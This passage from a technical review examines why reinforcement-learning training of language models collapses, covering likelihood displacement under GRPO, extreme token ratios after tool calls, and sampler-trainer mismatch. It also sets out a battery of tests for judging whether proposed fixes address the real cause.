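where $\eta$ is the step size and the sum includes all the answers in the group. If one answer in five is right, its advantage is 2 and each wrong answer's is −0.5. Suppose $U_+$ has length 1, and each wrong answer's gradient has length 2 and a cosine of 0.6 with $U_+$. The change is then $\eta\,(2\times1-4\times0.5\times1.2)=-0.4\,\eta$, so the right answer becomes less probable.

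This decline requires wrong answers with large gradients that resemble those of right answers. Gradients are large when the model considers an answer unlikely, and text returned by a search engine tends to make the model's next words less probable. Answers have similar gradients when they share most of their text. When asked who won a rugby league final, the model gave two answers that used nearly the same query and found the same documents. One concluded "North Queensland Cowboys". The other concluded "North Queensland" and was marked wrong, so GRPO penalised every token in it, including the good query. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as the search in a right answer. The decline also reinforces itself, because a less confident model writes more unlikely answers, which have larger gradients.

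Deng and colleagues checked the first link directly. For each question, they restored the model's weights, applied a single GRPO update and measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed. In the last phase of the run, this log-probability fell for more than half of the questions.

The fix adds a penalty for answers with an advantage of zero or more. If an update makes a whole turn of such an answer less probable, the penalty applies to the tokens whose probability fell. Without the penalty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 training was still stable at step 500. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Base answered an average of 48.0% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for the best GRPO checkpoint before collapse. GSPO also collapsed in this setting and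 benefited from the penalty, so treating all tokens of an answer equally was not enough to prevent collapse.

Deng and colleagues object that the mismatch doesn't explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO on such tasks. But if PPO's second network accurately predicts the reward from the text so far, it keeps training from discouraging a good search because of a later mistake, and by Marek and Ryabinin's analysis it also removes the drift. PPO's stability therefore fits both explanations. So does the success of the penalty, because the penalty also limits how far the policy moves, and the KL penalty in *Ring-Zero* kept the mismatch from growing in a similar way.

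### Rare tokens after tool calls

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a slower failure in agents that use tools over many turns. As training goes on, more of the text follows tool calls, where the reference policy often assigns tokens low probabilities. A few tokens with extreme probability ratios can then dominate an importance-weighted update.

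Averages over all tokens can miss this. Suppose that a tenth of all tokens follow tool calls and a tenth of those have a ratio of 20, while every other ratio is 1. The average absolute log-ratio is only 0.03, and its 95th percentile over all tokens is zero, yet the effective sample size is 28% of the number of tokens. The problem does show up in the 95th percentile over just the tokens after tool calls, which is 3.0.

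Microsoft's diagnostic measures the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio separately for text before and after tool calls. In a small experiment with an open-weight model, this value grew steadily after tool calls but not before them, while the loss, reward and entropy looked normal. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. Microsoft also recommends limiting the KL divergence and being able to return to earlier checkpoints. The experiments were short and small, and Microsoft presents them as evidence for the pattern, not for its exact size or timing. They show that unusual tool outputs contribute to extreme ratios, but not that these ratios cause a collapse.

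### Runs that fit more than one account

The accounts disagree most directly about why entropy and gradients surge together. Deng and colleagues attribute this to falling confidence in right answers. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports the same combination alongside a growing mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, and attributes it to a few extreme tokens. The sampler gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the trainer sometimes gave it only 0.01. For other tokens in the same answer, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001. Strict filtering kept the affected answers out of training.

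The mismatch ratio can grow because the model has become less confident or because the sampler and trainer disagree more. Yu and colleagues' displacement, the difference between the two engines' log-odds, helps to tell these causes apart. If the ratios spread out while the spread of the displacement stays constant, the model has become less confident and the engines disagree no more than before. For the tokens in *LongCat-Next*, the sampler's odds were about 66 times the trainer's, far too large a gap for low confidence to explain. Something had made the engines disagree, although training could first have moved the weights to a point where this happens.

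A correction for the mismatch can also cause the entropy problems it is meant to prevent. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) attributes sudden changes in entropy partly to the mismatch and partly to overfitting on easy prompts. But when Baidu's team added IcePop's masking to GSPO, entropy collapsed rapidly because the filter discarded many low-entropy answers. So even if a correction makes a run worse, the mismatch may still have been harming that run.

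An exact sampler would separate most of these accounts, since each predicts that its own warning sign will persist when the engines agree.

| Suspected cause | What should persist with an exact sampler | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Falling entropy among right answers | Make one update per batch, which rules out clipping |
| Loss of strategies | Inability to use a method on request, before accuracy falls | In the ordinary run, see whether this loss or the mismatch comes first |
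| Likelihood displacement | Right answers that become less probable after a single update | Remove the penalty on searches that wrong answers share with right ones |
| Extreme ratios after tool calls | A growing tail of update ratios | Plot mismatch and update ratios separately, before and after tool calls |

The last check matters because a log-ratio measured against the sampler's recorded probabilities combines the mismatch ratio and the update ratio. If only the mismatch ratio develops a heavy tail after tool calls, the tool calls have exposed a discrepancy between the engines. If the update ratio develops one too, aligning the engines won't be enough.

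## How can one tell whether a fix acts on the cause?

A stable run after a change to the algorithm is weak evidence about the cause of collapse, because almost anything that restrains training can postpone a collapse. In most of the proposed explanations, rounding differences lead to errors in the update, which then lead to worse answers. Intervening at any of these steps can keep the reward up for a while. If the fix acts on a late step, the earlier errors continue and may eventually overwhelm it.

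### Removing the cause and adding it back

The *removal* test compares two runs that differ only in the supposed cause, so that a side effect of the fix is not mistaken for the effect of removing the cause. The comparisons with exact engines come closest to this, since both runs used the same data, algorithm and learning rate. But in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, the trainer's arithmetic changed along with its agreement with the sampler. Running the new trainer kernels with an ordinary sampler would show whether the change in arithmetic matters.

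Another check is to remove the suspected cause in two unrelated ways. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* cites such a comparison by contributors to Hugging Face's training library TRL. Their sampler drew only from the most probable tokens, up to 95% of the total probability and at most 512 tokens, while the trainer used the whole vocabulary. Entropy over the last 20 of 300 steps was 3.63. Raising the 95% limit to 100% reduced it to 0.69, and restricting the trainer to the sampler's tokens reduced it to 0.54. The first fix changes the sampler and the second changes the trainer, so the similar results are most likely due to better agreement between the two. However, each figure comes from a single run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and high entropy alone does not mean that training has collapsed.

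If removing a factor prevents collapse, the factor was necessary in that setting. A *dose* test checks whether it is also sufficient, by adding it to a healthy run at several strengths. This helps distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies collapse. Dong and colleagues did this with token weights, and Marek and Ryabinin with offsets to the sampler's weights. In both cases stronger doses did damage sooner, which suggests that the dose mattered. The doses should include the level that occurs naturally, because a very large dose shows only that the mechanism is possible.

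A healthy run might also fail because any disturbance of that size would destabilize it. The *control* test therefore adds a disturbance without the property thought to matter, like Dong and colleagues' random weights or the random rejection of updates in the MIPU experiments. Matching the size of the original disturbance is difficult. For score centering, one could subtract the expected score computed for a different token in the same batch. The corrections would be as large as before but would no longer cancel the drift. If training were still stable, cancelling the drift could not be the reason for the stability.

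### Which quantity moves first

If a mismatch causes the reward to fall, it should grow before the reward falls. The *order* test checks this to avoid mistaking a consequence for a cause. The clearest example is Zhu and colleagues' exact-engine study, in which the mismatch grew 12 to 28 steps before the reward fell.

Such short leads are easy to miss when measurements are infrequent or smoothed. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* measured test accuracy every 20 or 50 steps, so its results can't date a fall in accuracy to within 12 steps. It also smooths some of its reward curves with a centred average over 25 steps. Each point includes the 12 steps after it, so a sudden fall appears to begin up to 12 steps early. Smoothing the reward in this way but not the mismatch could reverse the order in which they appear to change.

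Even if the intermediate quantity changes before the reward falls, a third factor could have caused both. Longer answers, for example, could raise a mismatch summed over the answer and later lower the reward through a different mechanism. Recording the intermediate quantity can still rule out an explanation. MIPU kept training stable while the mismatch continued to grow, so it can't have worked by stopping that growth.

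### Ruling out mere restraint

A fix for a particular cause should do nothing when that cause is absent. This *absence* test helps distinguish such a fix from a method that helps for some general reason, such as limiting how much the policy changes. Some fixes can be checked from their formulas. When the engines agree, every mismatch ratio is 1, so truncated importance sampling multiplies every token by 1. Yu and colleagues' calibrated cap, $1+\lambda(1-p)$, is never below 1, so it cuts nothing either. Score centering passes even in its approximate form, which records only 128 tokens, because its scaling factor $\rho$ is then 1 and every term of the correction is zero. GSPO and a lower learning rate, by contrast, change training whether or not the engines agree. Applying them to a run whose engines agree exactly would measure how much of their benefit is unrelated to the mismatch.

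The *step size* test checks for the most common form of restraint, which is a smaller policy change per update. Masks, penalties and rejected updates can all have this effect, so a fix may succeed because it slows learning. The test compares the run that uses the fix with a plain run whose learning rate is lowered until both move equally far per step, measured by the KL divergence between the trainer's policies before and after each update.

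The share of discarded tokens is a poor substitute for that measurement. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so halving all the gradients hardly changes the step, whereas under plain gradient descent it halves the step. Marek and Ryabinin used plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of 0.01, so in their experiments any correction that shrinks the gradient also shortens the step. Plotting the reward against the total distance moved, instead of the number of steps, would show whether a stabilised run only follows the same course more slowly.

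### Longer runs and more of them

The *duration* test continues training well past the point where the old recipe failed, to check whether the fix prevents collapse or only delays it. Surviving to twice the old collapse point shows only that the fix slows the damage by more than a factor of two. Longer training also reduces the risk of mistaking a temporary recovery for stability. The small GRPO run described at the start partly recovered before its final collapse, so an experiment that ended at step 1,500 would have missed the worst of the damage.

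No run is long enough to rule out every later collapse, but the trend of an intermediate quantity, such as the mismatch, helps. If the mismatch has levelled off, the fix has plausibly prevented collapse. If it is still growing, but more slowly, the fix has probably only delayed collapse. In Dong and colleagues' MoE experiment, truncated importance sampling slowed the growth of the mismatch but did not stop it.

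Finally, the *repetition* test guards against luck. If the ordinary recipe collapses in 60% of runs, a useless fix has a 40% chance of producing one stable run, but only a 6% chance of producing three in a row. Researchers often run three seeds on small models but rarely on large ones, as in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments. Testing on different models and tasks matters as much as repeating seeds, because the model, data, sampler and hardware may each cause their own kind of instability, as Dong and colleagues warn.

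The evaluation needs enough problems as well. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when he expanded it to 500 samples. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 problems and 2.2 with 500. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a separate test is needed even when the reward is rising.

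### Delay and prevention in LongCat-Next

*LongCat-Next*, a report by the Chinese company Meituan on a model for text, images and audio, describes the joint rise of entropy and mismatch mentioned earlier. It happened when the team trained the model to answer questions about images, and the model began to produce garbled text. The team traced failing answers to the extreme tokens discussed above, sometimes just one per answer. The trainer assigned such tokens a very low probability. Once one appeared, the text after it became unreliable, and training on that text made similar noise more likely in later answers.

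The team first tried truncated importance sampling and a related method it calls multiple importance sampling. Both delayed the surge in entropy by a few steps. It then used two filters to remove whole answers from the update. One drops an answer if its entropy is more than a set number of standard deviations above the batch average. The other drops an answer if the two engines' probabilities differ by more than a threshold at any token. The filters kept the noisy answers out of training, and the reward rose steadily.

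A token with a probability of 0.4 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer has a mismatch ratio of 0.025. Truncated importance sampling leaves small ratios unchanged, so the token entered the update with a fortieth of its normal weight, yet the collapse still came only a few steps later. Most of the damage must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably from the text after the token. The sampler and trainer gave that text similar probabilities, so its tokens kept weights near 1, even though the trainer's policy would almost never have reached it. Dropping the whole answer removes that text too, provided that the filter checks individual tokens, since an average over the answer would hide a single mismatched token.

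This is a good argument for filtering, but it doesn't establish where the trouble began. The filters don't change either engine, so the odd tokens still appear and are only kept from affecting the weights. The entropy filter also removes garbled answers whatever the cause, so it could have stabilised a run in which the mismatch was a by-product. Running each filter alone would help to separate these possibilities, as would dropping the same number of answers at random, matched for length. Testing with an exact sampler would be more decisive. If the mismatch is the source, the odd tokens should disappear and training should be stable without a filter.

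Importance sampling may have acted on the right cause even though it delayed the collapse only briefly, because removing part of a cause also produces a delay. The share of answers that the filters reject as training continues would help show whether they prevent the collapse or only delay it for longer. A constant share would suggest that the problem is contained, while a rising share would mean that the mismatch is still growing and would eventually leave too few answers to learn from.

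### Reproducing failures on smaller models

Running all these tests on a large model requires a lot of compute, especially when the failure takes hundreds of steps to appear. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) from Nanjing University and Huawei propose shrinking an MoE model by removing most of its experts and leaving the rest of the network and the routing rule intact.

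To decide which experts to keep, the method runs sample texts through the model and measures the experts' similarity by the router's weights for them, how often the router selects them together, and the inputs they receive. It groups similar experts and keeps the most frequently used one from each group, without averaging weights or retraining.

| Model | Experts per layer | Processors | Time per step | Accuracy on GSM8K |
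|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 16 | 129 s | 93.5% |
| Its proxy | 48 | 8 | 115 s | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 256 | 512 | 50 min | 95.0% |
| Its proxy | 16 | 64 | 12 min | 58.5% |

The DeepSeek proxy needs one thirty-third of the original's processor time per step. To test whether a proxy fails in the same way as its original, the group introduced two faults into Qwen3-30B-A3B and its 48-expert proxy. The first fault lowered the precision of a scaling factor used to calculate the sampler's log-probabilities. In both models, the log-probability gap shifted and the KL divergence rose. The second fault switched off the weight updates, and the reward stopped improving in both.

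Wang and colleagues count a fault as reproduced if the same kind of anomaly appears and the measurements move in the same direction over time, even if by different amounts. This standard is lenient, since switching off the updates would stop any model from learning, and a simpler proxy that kept only the most frequently used experts also reproduced the precision fault. A proxy made by merging experts could not train stably, so shrinking a model can introduce a new failure.

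Neither fault resembles a collapse that develops by itself after hundreds of steps, and a proxy may be a poor guide to that kind of collapse. The proxy starts with much lower accuracy, so it receives different rewards and learns from different mistakes. The original also selects eight experts from 128, while the proxy has only 48, so the scores near the cut-off are probably closer together in the original and rounding errors should change the selection more often. Proxies therefore seem best suited to finding software faults and discarding fixes that plainly don't work. Before relying on a proxy to study a slow collapse, a designer would want to see it collapse in the same way as the original at least once, and to see the same fix work on both.

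### When exaggerated mismatch misleads

The alternative is to keep the model and enlarge the mismatch so that failures come sooner, which saves a lot of compute. Marek and Ryabinin's 108 runs with offset weights on a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 280 GPU-hours, or 2.6 per run, while their runs with the 30-billion-parameter model averaged about 80 GPU-hours each.

Such short runs can mislead if the exaggerated mismatch differs in kind from the natural one. In their experiments, training with PPO's clipping stayed stable under severe staleness but not under quantization, so the size of a mismatch doesn't determine which fix works. An offset to all the weights also disturbs every token to some extent, whereas the damage in *LongCat-Next* began with one or two tokens per answer. A method could do well on the first problem and fail on the second, particularly if short answers leave few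 later tokens for a bad one to affect.

Exaggerating the mismatch can also make a test misleading when a fix has a threshold. A cap of 2 on the weights leaves much of the bias in place when ratios above 2 are common, but under a mild mismatch it rarely acts and the correction is nearly exact. Capped weights therefore look worse in an exaggerated test than they would in ordinary use. Li and colleagues' TRIAGE might instead look better under a severe mismatch than under a mild one, because its gate responds only to large gaps.

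Testing several doses of mismatch makes extrapolation safer than testing one. If damage accumulates in proportion to the mismatch, halving the mismatch should roughly double the time to collapse. A designer can check whether the measured times follow this rule before extending it to natural conditions. If the methods rank differently at different doses, extrapolation is unsafe, and one long run at the natural level is more informative than many short ones.

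### The main fixes against the tests

In the table, a clear counterexample in any published run counts as a failure. A fix fails the removal test if it removes only part of its supposed cause or changes many other things. Methods that don't change the size of the updates pass the step size test. For exact engines and FP16, some of the evidence comes from experiments that varied only the sampler's precision. For GSPO, the dose and control results come from reweighting its tokens.

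| Fix and supposed cause | Passed | Failed | Not tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact engines (mismatch) | All eight | – | Tasks other than mathematics |
| FP16 (coarse rounding) | Removal, dose, step size, duration | Repetition | Control, order, absence |
| Routing replay, R3 (different experts) | Removal, absence, step size, duration | Repetition | Dose, control, order |
| Truncated importance sampling (biased objective) | Absence | Removal, dose, duration, repetition | Control, order, step size |
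| Calibrated importance sampling (biased objective, noisy weights) | Control, absence, repetition (accuracy only) | Removal | Dose, order, step size, duration |
| Score centering (drift) | Removal, dose, absence, duration, repetition | – | Control, order, step size |
| GSPO (unequal token weights) | Dose, control, order | Removal, absence, duration, repetition | Step size |
| TRIAGE (updates that widen the gap) | Order, absence, duration, repetition | Removal | Dose, control, step size |
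| Penalty on disagreement (growing mismatch) | Absence, duration, repetition | Removal | Dose, control, order, step size |
| MIPU (updates that don't carry over to the sampler) | Control, absence, step size, duration, repetition | Removal | Dose, order |
| Learning-rate decay (large, noisy steps) | Removal, dose | Absence, duration, repetition | Control, order (step size doesn't apply) |
| *LongCat-Next* filters (a few extreme tokens) | Duration | Removal, absence | Dose, control, order, step size, repetition |
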